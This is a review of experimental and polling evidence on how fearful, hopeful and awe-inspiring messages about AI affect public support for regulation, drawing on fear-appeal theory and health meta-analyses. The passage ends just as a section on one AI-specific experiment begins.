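# Fear, Hope and Awe in Messages about AI: Experimental Evidence on Public Support for Regulation

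## What these experiments measure, and where public opinion stands

Messages about artificial intelligence often appeal to emotion. Campaign groups warn of mass unemployment or human extinction, companies promise cures for disease, and journalists report new systems with alarm or wonder. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers study whether such messages change what people want governments to do about AI. Emotional framing means presenting an issue so as to arouse a particular emotion, usually through the choice of facts and tone. A fear appeal tries to persuade people to accept a recommendation, such as a new law, by describing a threat. A hope appeal presents a good outcome as possible and shows a way to reach it. Awe is what people feel when they encounter something so vast that it does not fit their existing understanding, and it can be pleasant or threatening.

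### How a survey experiment works

Most of the good evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit a sample, usually online, and randomly assign each person to see one of several messages or to join a control group, which sees no message or one on an unrelated subject. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics, prior worry about AI and everything else, including traits the survey didn't measure. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the message is the likely cause.

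In an invented example, half of 2,000 adults read a short article about an AI system that shuts down a hospital's computers. The other half, the control group, read about the history of the bicycle. Afterwards, 71% of the hospital readers and 66% of the control group say they want more regulation of AI. The treatment effect is the difference, five percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about four points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from one point to nine. If the survey had used a seven-point scale and the groups had averaged 5.6 and 5.4, researchers would usually report the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. With a standard deviation of 1.6, a gap of 0.2 is an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations, which is small.

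None of this shows that fear caused the difference in support. The researcher also needs at least a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the article aroused the intended emotion. If the hospital readers report no more fear than the bicycle readers, the experiment cannot show how fear affects support for regulation, even if support changed. If they do report more, the cause is still uncertain, because the article also taught them something about hospitals. Researchers often then turn to mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the five-point difference is due to measured fear. This estimate can be biased because the computer randomly assigned only the articles. People who scare easily may favour strict rules for other reasons, and the analysis cannot fully separate those reasons from the effect of fear.

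### Emotion, content and topic

A researcher could vary emotion alone by writing up the same hospital failure twice with the same facts, once in flat prose and once from the viewpoint of a terrified patient. They could vary content by comparing an article about the hospital failure with one about AI that catches cancers early. They could vary topic by giving separate groups articles about lost jobs, harm to children, or existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss.

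Most studies of AI messages vary the content or topic, so readers' feelings change along with the facts they are given. If a risk article raises support for regulation, it may have frightened readers or given them a reason they lacked. For a campaigner, "tell people about hospital failures" is therefore a safer lesson to draw from such a study than "frighten people more".

Polls suggest that people's feelings about AI vary with the topic. Chapman University ranks what Americans fear each year, and according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), the fear that AI will harm the political process came third this spring. AI hurting the economy came seventh, and AI hurting the environment fell just outside the top 18. In a March telephone poll reported in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the public saw more harm than good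 from AI in daily life and education but was divided over its impact on health care. An experiment that compares an article about elections with one about medicine is therefore comparing topics that already worry people to different degrees, whatever the tone of the articles.

YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens from March 31 to April 2 about their feelings on advances in AI, letting them tick every description that applied. 54% ticked cautious, 47% concerned and 38% skeptical. A person can be all three without feeling afraid, so a manipulation check that asks only about "concern" may measure a considered judgement instead of an emotion.

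### Risk, support, intention and action

Accounts of this research often confuse four outcomes. Perceived risk is how likely or how serious a person thinks a harm is. Support for a policy is a view about what a government should do. Intention to act is what people say they will do, such as write to a legislator. Action is what they actually do, which researchers can measure, for example, by counting who signs a petition. A few AI experiments offer participants a real petition to sign.

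A message about AI can affect perceived risk, support for regulation and political action differently. An article about AI in hospitals might make many readers rate AI as riskier, persuade fewer of them that the law should change, and leave the number who write to a legislator unchanged. Each step takes more effort than the last. Agreeing with a survey statement takes almost none, while writing a letter can take an evening and requires perceived efficacy, the belief that a remedy would work and that one can help bring it about. Any headline claim that a message "works" therefore needs to specify the outcome.

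### Opinion in late 2026

Messages about AI reach a public that is already wary. In early October 2026, the progressive polling project Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support for more regulation had grown by six points since December 2025. Among frequent AI users, 62% wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology.

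Polls also commonly ask about the speed of AI development. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press's article on the poll, reports that 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers a February survey that also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. Almost the same share as in the later poll, 63%, said "too quickly", but only 19% said "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The surveys were seven months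 apart, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some respondents call the pace about right when they have no opinion.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), published by Our World in Data in November, is the most careful comparison of question wordings. It compares five US surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, all of which sampled the population at random. Answers varied with the options offered, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Some 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. When Pew first asked this question, in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one, compared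 with more than five to one now. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% good. In October, Ipsos found that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that included the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. He interprets the total, 73%, as the share who believe there is such a risk. That goes a little further than the question does. Its wording introduces the possibility and measures only concern about it, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still honestly answer "somewhat".

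He left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one notorious opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. Many survey experiments recruit from such panels. The problem is less severe when comparing treatment and control groups, since both include careless or unusual respondents, but the control group's answers are still a poor guide to what the country thinks.

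Two of the autumn polls also show that support for regulating AI does not always follow perceived risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from September 18 to 21. A few weeks later, Navigator found that 74%, 56% and 61% of these groups, respectively, wanted more regulation. Republicans were much less likely than independents to call the risks very serious, but more likely to want more regulation. The pollsters and questions differ, so the exact gaps mean little, but many people seem to want rules for AI without thinking its dangers very serious.

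### Regulation in general and regulation in particular

People can easily favour "more regulation" because the phrase doesn't include a cost or a regulator, and each respondent can imagine the rule they like best, whether that is a label on fake videos or a halt to the whole industry. They can't do this when a question specifies the measure.

A licensing agency needs public trust. Navigator asked respondents to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 33% chose a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, while 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll of registered voters in which 6 in 10 thought AI use was moving too fast and 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly, so many voters must hold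 both views.

A pause raises the question of whether another country would overtake the US. In June 2026, about four in ten Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, and only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A ban may get more support when its target is narrow. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. However, voters who oppose this work may not support a law against it.

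Support can fall quickly when a poll question mentions costs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data center in their area. Support dropped to 23% if the center added $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it added $50. The poll measured support for building data centers, not for regulating AI, but there is no obvious reason why support for a rule that made AI services more expensive would not fall too.

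Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested which regulatory designs people prefer using a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomise the features of the options people choose between. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals on AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

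Proposals aimed at safety were about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than proposals aimed at innovation, roughly four times the advantage of government over firms or of international over national rules. Respondents chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, a bias nearly as large as some of the real preferences, but this did not distort the results because randomisation made every feature appear equally often in both positions. American respondents showed no clear preference between national and international rules. In the workplace, respondents overall did not clearly prefer either governments or firms.

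The experiment varied the content of policies but not emotion or persuasive messages, and each block of questions opened with a balanced account of benefits and risks. People who had earlier rated AI as riskier leaned more strongly towards safety, while left-right ideology made little difference. A message that raised perceived risk might also raise demand for safety rules, but the experiment did not randomise perceived risk, and people who see AI as riskier may differ in other ways. The proposals were also abstract. For example, "safety against AI harms" did not specify a cost or list forbidden systems.

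Only about 61% of the study's respondents passed a demanding attention check. Preferences were slightly sharper among those who passed, so inattention probably blurs effects more than it creates them. This matters for every experiment that asks people to read something, because the average treatment effect includes people who barely looked at the text.

### The ceiling, and what lies below it

Before the experiment began, Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how strongly they agreed "that AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 across the seven countries and 5.40 in the United States. The US standard deviation was 1.59, so the US average was only about one standard deviation below the top of the scale. Anyone who had already answered 7 could not register any increase in support.

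A message has less room to raise support that is already high, which is known as a ceiling effect. Suppose a message wins over one in ten of the people who do not yet agree with it. If support starts at 30%, the message gains seven points. If it starts at the 66% Navigator found, the gain is 3.4 points. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so the gain there would be about two points. Smaller effects are also harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point gain, a researcher needs about 700 people in each group, and for the 3.4-point gain about 3,000. An experiment with a few hundred people per group that finds no effect on support for "regulation" is therefore very weak evidence that the message doesn't persuade people.

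Because two thirds of the public already support regulation, messages have more room to lower support than to raise it. If people who read about AI's dangers end up more in favour of regulation than people who read about its benefits, the benefits article may have caused the whole gap by lowering support. Ruling this out requires a control group. Messages have more room to raise outcomes that start lower, such as support for a specific pause or signatures on a petition.

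Salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others, also starts low. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, though no issue had risen more over the previous year. That spring, only 6% of the senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) named AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93% named inflation. Navigator found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. That rise was not an experimental result, and with so much AI news in those months it would be hard to credit it to any one campaign.

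Even so, 61% chose inflation in the same October poll. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report from the week before the election, lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' top priorities. Two thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but about one in five would include AI in a list of five issues for Washington to address. A message that raised the second share without changing the first could matter a good deal to a legislator, and an experiment that measured only support for regulation would miss that effect.

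## How fear and hope persuade: theory and health experiments

Psychologists developed the main theories of frightening messages while studying health advice, such as brushing your teeth, getting a tetanus shot or quitting smoking. People who follow such advice protect themselves directly, but supporting a law on AI makes no one safer until legislators pass it and regulators enforce it. The theories still help in guessing which AI messages should work, but most of the experiments behind them did not measure support for a law.

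### The dental experiment

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment on 200 high-school students in Connecticut. They recorded three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, all with the same speaker, the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. According to William Allen's summary in *Attitude and Opinion Change*, the strong version emphasized pain, disease and bodily damage. The moderate version described those dangers more factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them. A fourth group served as the control. The design comes close to varying emotion while keeping the useful content the same, which few experiments on AI messages do.

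The students answered a health questionnaire a week before the lecture, another immediately after it and a third a week later. They learned the facts equally well from all three versions. They found the strong version more interesting and of higher quality, but disliked it more. Those who heard the minimal version followed the advice most, and the strong version produced no significant change in how students looked after their teeth. When the experimenters presented an argument against the lecture a week after it, those who had heard the minimal version resisted the argument best.

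Janis and Feshbach's explanation was that a frightened listener wants relief. If the advice doesn't fully provide that relief, the listener stays tense and has a motive to ignore the threat or play it down. Psychologists now call this defensive avoidance. Janis and others later proposed that persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls, forming a curve shaped like an upside-down U.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, an older marketing article, lists several replications of the dental study and one failure, in which the experimenters could not get Air Force recruits to feel different degrees of fear about their teeth. It also describes how Howard Leventhal tried to persuade Yale seniors to take free tetanus shots and found that the more frightening appeal worked better. Boster and Mongeau, in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*,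 called the accumulated findings paradoxical because some experiments favoured high fear and others low.

Both famous studies are more complicated than the usual accounts suggest. In a 1954 follow-up, Janis and Feshbach divided students by how anxious they were. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, found that the stronger appeal did worse by 0.14 standard deviations among 80 less anxious students and by 0.68 among 51 anxious ones, so strong fear backfired mostly among people who worried easily. They also record Leventhal's tetanus result as an effect on attitudes and intentions, not on vaccination. In Leventhal's 1965 report, practical instructions increased vaccination. About 28% of students who received a campus map and a prompt to plan a time went for the shot, compared with about 3% of those who did not.

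### Protection motivation theory

In the first version of his protection motivation theory, from 1975, the psychologist Ronald Rogers shifted attention from how afraid people feel to what they believe. He proposed that a frightening message works by changing three beliefs: that the harm would be bad (severity), that it could happen to oneself (susceptibility, which Rogers called vulnerability), and that the recommended action would prevent it (response efficacy).

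Rogers proposed that motivation is the product of the three beliefs. Suppose a smoker rates the severity of lung cancer at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and their own susceptibility at 0.8, but rates the benefit of quitting now at 0. The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0 = 0, so the smoker has no motivation to quit, and a more horrifying picture of cancer would not change that.

In 1983 he revised the theory and dropped the strict multiplication. He added self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the action, and the drawbacks of acting. In the revised theory, people weigh severity and susceptibility against the rewards of carrying on as before, such as the pleasure of smoking. They also weigh response efficacy and self-efficacy against the drawbacks of acting, such as withdrawal. Motivation to protect oneself depends on both comparisons, and researchers usually measure it by asking what people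 intend to do. Fear plays a modest part because it makes the harm seem worse, but motivation depends mainly on the beliefs.

### The extended parallel process model

Leventhal suggested in 1970 that a frightened person has two problems, the danger and the unpleasant feeling, and can work on either. In 1992 Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined this idea with Rogers's four beliefs in her extended parallel process model, which is meant to predict which problem a person will work on.

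In Witte's account, people who encounter a frightening message first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest and the message has no effect. If it seems serious and likely to reach them, they become afraid, and the fear prompts them to judge whether the remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. When this perceived efficacy is strong enough to match the threat, people think about the danger and accept the advice, which Witte called danger control. When the threat outweighs it, they manage their fear instead, which Witte called fear control. They may stop reading, decide that the risk is exaggerated or turn against whoever is trying to scare them.

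The model implies that the same increase in fear can help or hurt persuasion. For example, a reader who rates the threat at 6 out of 10 and the remedy at 7 would be willing to act. If a more alarming message raised the threat to 9 but left the remedy at 7, the reader would become defensive instead. This could explain Janis and Feshbach's result, if the strong lecture frightened students more than brushing could reassure them.

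The weakness of Witte's model is that nobody knows in advance at what point threat stops helping. A threat score of 9 and an efficacy score of 7 come from different questions, and their units aren't comparable. A researcher can therefore explain either result afterwards, by saying that efficacy was high enough if a frightening message works and too low if it fails. The fair test is an experiment that varies threat and efficacy separately. Under the model, threat should help when efficacy is high and fail or backfire when efficacy is low.

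### Hope

Richard Lazarus's appraisal theory holds that each emotion results from a person's judgement about their situation. In *Emotion and Adaptation* (1991), he connected hope with fearing the worst while yearning for something better. On this view, people hope only when they face some threat or uncertainty.

Charles Snyder defined hope as seeing routes to a goal, which he called pathways, and believing one can follow them, which he called agency. The communication researcher Amy Chadwick used appraisal theory to work out what a hope appeal has to contain. In her 2015 account, people feel hope when they judge that a future outcome is important, fits their goals, would improve on the present and is possible. A company advertisement about AI curing cancer might meet all four conditions but give viewers nothing to do, so it would be hopeful in Chadwick's sense but offer little of Snyder's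 agency.

Pathways are close to response efficacy, and agency is close to self-efficacy. A campaigner who ends a frightening message with a workable remedy has therefore probably added hope, intentionally or not. Robin Nabi, another communication researcher, proposed this sequence in 2015 as a form of what she called emotional flow, in which a message moves its audience from one emotion to another. The threat first draws attention through fear, and then the solution turns fear into hope, which keeps people engaged and gives them a reason to act.

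An AI message that follows this pattern might open with a retired teacher who lost her savings to a cloned voice, then describe a bill that would make banks delay suspicious transfers, and close with the date of the committee vote. To test Nabi's idea, a researcher would need to show the same material in both orders and measure fear and hope at the midpoint as well as at the end. If order made no difference, the message's effect would come from the bill rather than from the shift from fear to hope. Theories of awe are less clear about where to put the remedy.

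Hopeful messages have not always worked better than the alternatives in health research. A University of Houston experiment, *Effects of Feedback and Persuasive Communications on Dental Hygiene Behavior*, showed junior-high students either an optimistic or a frightening film about their teeth. The researchers used a chemical indicator to check how well students had brushed, and repeated the check up to ten weeks later. They had predicted that the optimistic film would improve brushing more than the control conditions did, but the results did not support this.

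### What the four beliefs mean for a citizen

For AI regulation, severity is the belief that AI could do serious harm. Susceptibility, the belief that the harm could happen to oneself, is harder to raise. Someone may accept that AI will destroy many jobs and still expect to keep their own, or agree that a cloned voice could fool a pensioner but doubt that it would fool them. Extinction would affect everyone, so doubts about it concern whether it will happen at all.

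The effect of a threat may also depend on who is threatened. Tannenbaum and colleagues list a 1965 experiment by Powell in which stronger threats to the listener's family raised agreement by 0.84 standard deviations, stronger threats to the listener lowered it by 0.52, and stronger threats to the nation had no effect. Each comparison had fewer than 30 people, so these figures could easily be noise. The question is still relevant because AI messages often describe threats to the country or to humanity, which health experiments seldom do.

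Response efficacy is the belief that the proposed law would reduce the harm. Judging a vaccine's efficacy means judging one product, but judging a law's includes judging whether the regulator will be competent, whether companies will comply and whether firms abroad will carry on as before. Many people start out doubtful, as the Fox News poll on faith in the federal government showed.

The frightening part of a message about AI can increase doubt that regulation would work. Describing AI as able to deceive its makers and escape their control makes an inspector with a checklist seem weaker, whereas describing tetanus as agonising doesn't make the vaccine seem weaker. Messages about existential risk may therefore raise perceived severity while lowering perceived response efficacy, which in Witte's model is the combination most likely to produce defensive reactions. Messages about fraud or unsafe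 chatbots have less of this problem because the remedies are familiar.

Most adults know how to sign a petition or write to a legislator, so in the narrow sense their self-efficacy is high, but they doubt that doing so would matter. Suppose a woman thinks a licensing law would prevent half the harm she fears, and that a national campaign has a one-in-five chance of getting it passed. The campaign then offers a tenth of the protection she wants, which may be worth having, but her own signature changes its chances by almost nothing. She has little reason to sign if she thinks as an individual, but some reason if she thinks as one of a million people. Political messages therefore need collective efficacy, the belief that a group can bring about the result, whereas a health leaflet can rely on self-efficacy.

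The beliefs that matter should also depend on which outcome a researcher measures. Doubts about their own influence should discourage people from signing petitions and writing letters more than from stating an opinion. If the theories are right, adding efficacy information to a frightening AI message should increase action more than it shifts opinion.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average effect, usually expressed in standard deviations. Several research teams have published meta-analyses of fear appeals, and they disagree more about the role of efficacy than about the effect of fear.

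Witte and Allen (2000), in *A Meta-analysis of Fear Appeals*, found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Strong fear combined with high-efficacy messages produced the greatest change in behaviour, and strong fear with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. Witte's model predicts this pattern, and health campaigners often cite the finding, but its statistical support is weaker than the citations suggest. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point out that the final step of the 2000 analysis used ordinary analysis of variance instead of the version designed for meta-analysis, and that its "high efficacy" messages could contain self-efficacy information, response efficacy information, or both.

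Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) made the sharper criticism that most experiments in earlier reviews had not varied threat and efficacy separately, and that many had measured intentions rather than behaviour. They kept only experiments that varied both and recorded behaviour, and concluded that threat changes behaviour only when efficacy is high. Bigsby and Albarracín report that fear appeals in this review had an average effect on behaviour of 0.11, which chance could explain. High fear did better by 0.31 when both kinds of efficacy were high than when either was low. The first estimate pools eight comparisons and the second pools six, so the claim that threat works only with efficacy rests on few comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite the result as an example of negative effects, while Bigsby and Albarracín call it null.

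Tannenbaum and colleagues included as many studies as they could, covering 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. Messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, described the harm as severe and the audience as susceptible, or recommended a one-time action instead of a repeated one. They also worked better when more of the audience were women. In experiments with at least three levels of fear, high fear did not do worse than moderate fear, which is evidence against the upside-down U.

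Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals work less well without an efficacy statement, but their data did not support the stronger claim that such appeals backfire. Some individual studies in their table show the difference efficacy makes clearly. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, greater threat changed behaviour by 0.36 standard deviations when the message described the remedy as having low efficacy, 0.52 at medium efficacy and 1.71 at high efficacy, with more than 230 people in each comparison. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 study of anti-smoking messages, greater threat had almost no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and raised them by 0.81 when it was high.

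In the most recent large review, Bigsby and Albarracín used data from 158 comparisons and 19,736 people to examine which kind of efficacy information helps. The average effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.31. Fear appeals that told people the remedy works averaged 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people that they could carry out the remedy made no difference, with averages of 0.29 for appeals that included this information and 0.31 for those that didn't.

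This conflicts with *Sixty Years of Fear Appeal Research* (2014), in which Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues reviewed six meta-analyses and concluded that coping information, "especially self-efficacy", matters more than threat. They advised health campaigns to consider methods other than fear. The conflict is partly due to differences in what researchers measured. Bigsby and Albarracín coded what messages contained, and an encouraging message may not make readers feel more capable. In a 2014 review of risk messages more broadly, Sheeran and colleagues pooled interventions that had raised both kinds of perceived efficacy and found a much larger effect of 0.98, though from only seven comparisons.

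Settling the matter would take experiments that vary response efficacy and self-efficacy independently and measure intention or behaviour, but Bigsby and Albarracín found only one, by Wurtele and Maddux in 1987. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' table, that study's largest effect of threat, 1.42, comes from the group that received no efficacy message, which is the opposite of what Witte's model predicts. The effect was 1.22 in the group that received both kinds of message and −0.11 in the group that received only the self-efficacy message. Each figure comes from only 40 people and the pattern is erratic, so the study settles little. On balance, there is a good case for telling people that a remedy works, but whether it helps to tell them they can carry it out is unproven.

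Health researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear Appeals to Promote Better Health Behaviors* reports that Kok and colleagues reopened the debate in 2018 by arguing that fear appeals are effective only in very rare cases. Their argument drew seven published comments. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, regards them as ineffective.

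### Backfire, and fear itself

No review found that fear appeals backfire on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues could not identify any circumstances in which they do. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, even appeals that cast doubt on the remedy had a positive average effect of 0.23. The average for appeals that told people the remedy would be hard to carry out was 0.09, which could be due to chance. Some individual studies did show reversals. In Smalec and Klingle's 2000 study, greater threat lowered the recommended behaviour by 0.60 when efficacy was low and raised it by 1.40 when efficacy was high, with 22 people in each comparison.

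A message that persuades people on average can also have the opposite effect on a minority, as it did on the anxious dental students. Experimenters also usually make sure that participants read or watch the message, so the results include people who would have turned it off at home. Health experiments are therefore better at showing that a frightening message persuades people who see all of it than at showing how it affects a public that can look away. The evidence on avoidance and fatalism about AI needs separate treatment.

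These reviews provide less evidence about fear than their titles suggest. Only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 studies measured how afraid people felt, mostly as a manipulation check. The others compared messages that depicted more or less danger, which changes content as well as emotion. The distinction matters because a message may frighten people without changing their behavior. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments on road safety with 3,044 people. The messages frightened drivers a great deal, with a correlation of 0.64 between seeing one and reporting fear, but had no significant effect on how people drove in laboratory tests.

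### From a tetanus shot to a law

Vaccination is the health behaviour that most resembles support for a policy, because people can do either one once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were more effective for one-time behaviours than for repeated ones. Signing a petition is also a one-time act, and it takes only a minute, so a frightened person can do it before the fear wears off.

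Health messages and AI messages differ more than they resemble each other. A student who gets a tetanus shot gains protection in return for a sore arm, and no organised group defends the disease. A voter who backs a licensing law for AI may face higher prices, may get nothing if Congress ignores the issue, and will hear companies argue that the law is a mistake. Janis and Feshbach's finding on counter-arguments deserves more attention here than it usually gets, because political messages usually meet opposition. If the strong lecture left students less able to resist a contrary argument a week later, a frightening AI message could do well in a ten-minute survey but lose its advantage once opposing advertisements start. One school experiment from 1953 can't establish that, but it is a reason to survey people again a week later.

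Bigsby and Albarracín's review suggests that fear appeals weaken as the subject becomes less personal. About 80% of its messages were on health. Those about vaccines, disease or weight had an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, and those about cancer 0.55. The average was 0.06 for messages about environmental or social concerns, based on 11 comparisons with 2,228 people. Even those comparisons measured what people did or intended to do themselves, not which laws they wanted.

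On the seven-point regulation question in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, an effect of 0.29 would move the US average by nearly half a point, and an effect of 0.06 would move it by a tenth of a point. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, an experiment needs about 190 people per group for the larger one and about 4,400 for the smaller. An AI message will probably have a smaller effect than the average health message, so a researcher who plans a sample assuming the two are equal may find no effect even when the message works.

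One point in favour of the comparison is that support for regulation is an opinion, and opinions are easier to change than habits such as brushing or careful driving. Tannenbaum and colleagues' broad average includes attitudes, so it is more relevant to a survey question about regulation. Peters and colleagues' review, which counts only behaviour, is the better guide to whether people sign petitions or write letters.

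### Emotion without a relevant argument

If fear or anger itself shifts policy views, it should do so even when its source has nothing to do with the policy. In *Emotions and Policy Views*, Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025) tried to test this with two experiments in the United States in late 2024. They showed participants short videos to arouse emotions, then asked about policy, but included no questions about AI.

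The first experiment took place in the days before the presidential election, with about 3,800 respondents, though the draft gives smaller totals elsewhere, down to 3,512, after exclusions. One group watched two one-minute videos about a California wildfire, and another watched two of lakes and mountains with peaceful music. A control group saw no video. Everyone then answered questions on trade, immigration, taxes and democracy. Compared with the control group, the wildfire group reported more anger (0.70 standard deviations), more outrage (0.78) and somewhat more fear (0.26).

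Their policy views moved too, though by much less. Support for restricting immigration rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per question, opposition to free trade by about the same, and support for redistribution by about 0.09. The trade result was only marginally significant. The wildfire group moved toward Republican positions on trade and immigration and toward Democratic ones on redistribution. Algan and colleagues also asked whether people would sign petitions on the MeToo movement, abortion and guns, but the videos had no detectable effect on the answers.

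The experiment varied emotion and content together, although they describe the result as an effect of emotion separate from policy content because the video was unrelated to the policies. The wildfire videos were about a power company, PG&E, whose failure to replace old equipment started the fire, and a government that let it off with a small fine. A viewer could reasonably conclude that corporations get away with too much and should pay more tax, which is one of the redistribution questions. The same group also received loaded questions before each topic. On trade, the prompt mentioned China and asked "what makes you really angry and revolted?" The content was still further from the policy questions than in a typical AI study.

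The second experiment, on climate change, separated fear from anger. The fear videos showed a woman trapped in her car by a forest fire and let viewers hear another woman, inside a burning house, talking to firefighters. They blamed nobody. The anger videos were the PG&E ones. A further group saw the peaceful landscapes and a control group saw nothing. Algan and colleagues report their results as indices that add up several standardised answers. Dividing each index by its number of questions gives the average shift per question, in standard deviations from the control group:

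| Outcome | Fear videos | Anger videos |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fear | 1.18 | 0.51 |
| Reported anger | 0.55 | 1.29 |
| Beliefs about climate change (3 questions) | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Support for climate policies (8 questions) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Support for redistributive climate policies (2 questions) | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Willingness to change own behaviour (2 questions) | 0.07 | 0.12 |

All four sets of views changed by a statistically significant amount after the anger videos, but none did after the fear videos, even though the fear videos frightened people more than most AI articles could. The fear estimate for climate policies is fairly precise. The true effect probably lies between −0.04 and 0.08 per question, well below the average for health messages. *The Rise of Anger* (2026), the later version of the same working paper, reports the same contrast between anger and fear.

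One explanation, based on Witte's model, is that the fear videos presented a terrible threat but no remedy for viewers to accept. Another, which needs no theory of emotion, is that the anger videos supplied an argument that the fear videos lacked, with a negligent company and a regulator that failed to punish it. This experiment can't tell the two apart because it didn't keep those facts constant and vary only the tone. It does suggest that a frightening story about AI may build less support for regulation than an equally vivid story that says which company was careless.

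The gap between fear and anger is also less certain than it appears in the table. In their tables, Algan and colleagues compare each video with the control group, not with the other video. The effects of fear and anger on people's own behaviour differ by 0.05, roughly the size of the statistical error. The fear videos also significantly raised agreement that everyone should fly less, a question outside the four indices. The increase was 0.16 standard deviations, slightly more than for the anger videos.

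Exclusions may also have biased the climate experiment. The researchers dropped 1,338 people who did not watch a video to the end and another 528 who could not identify its topic. Only people assigned a video could fail these checks, and those who turn off a distressing film may differ from those who finish it. Algan and colleagues found that overall differences in drop-out were small, but excluding people who look away will tend to hide defensive avoidance.

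Neither experiment tested hope. The landscape videos made people calmer and more cheerful, but this had little effect on the policies they supported. A calm viewer has nothing to hope for in Lazarus's terms, and the videos gave viewers neither the goal nor the route to it that hope requires in Snyder's theory. These results are therefore very weak evidence of how people would respond to a message that describes a danger from AI and then a law that would reduce it.

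## One experiment comparing fearful and hopeful articles about AI

In 2023 Johanna Roniger, a master's student at the University of Oxford, ran an experiment comparing fearful and hopeful articles about catastrophic risk from AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups of about 300. Three groups each read a different article. One article was meant to arouse fear, another was meant to arouse hope, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control and read none of them. No other experiment on AI regulation compares fear and hope so directly, but it is easy to read too much into Roniger's results.

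### The articles and the questions

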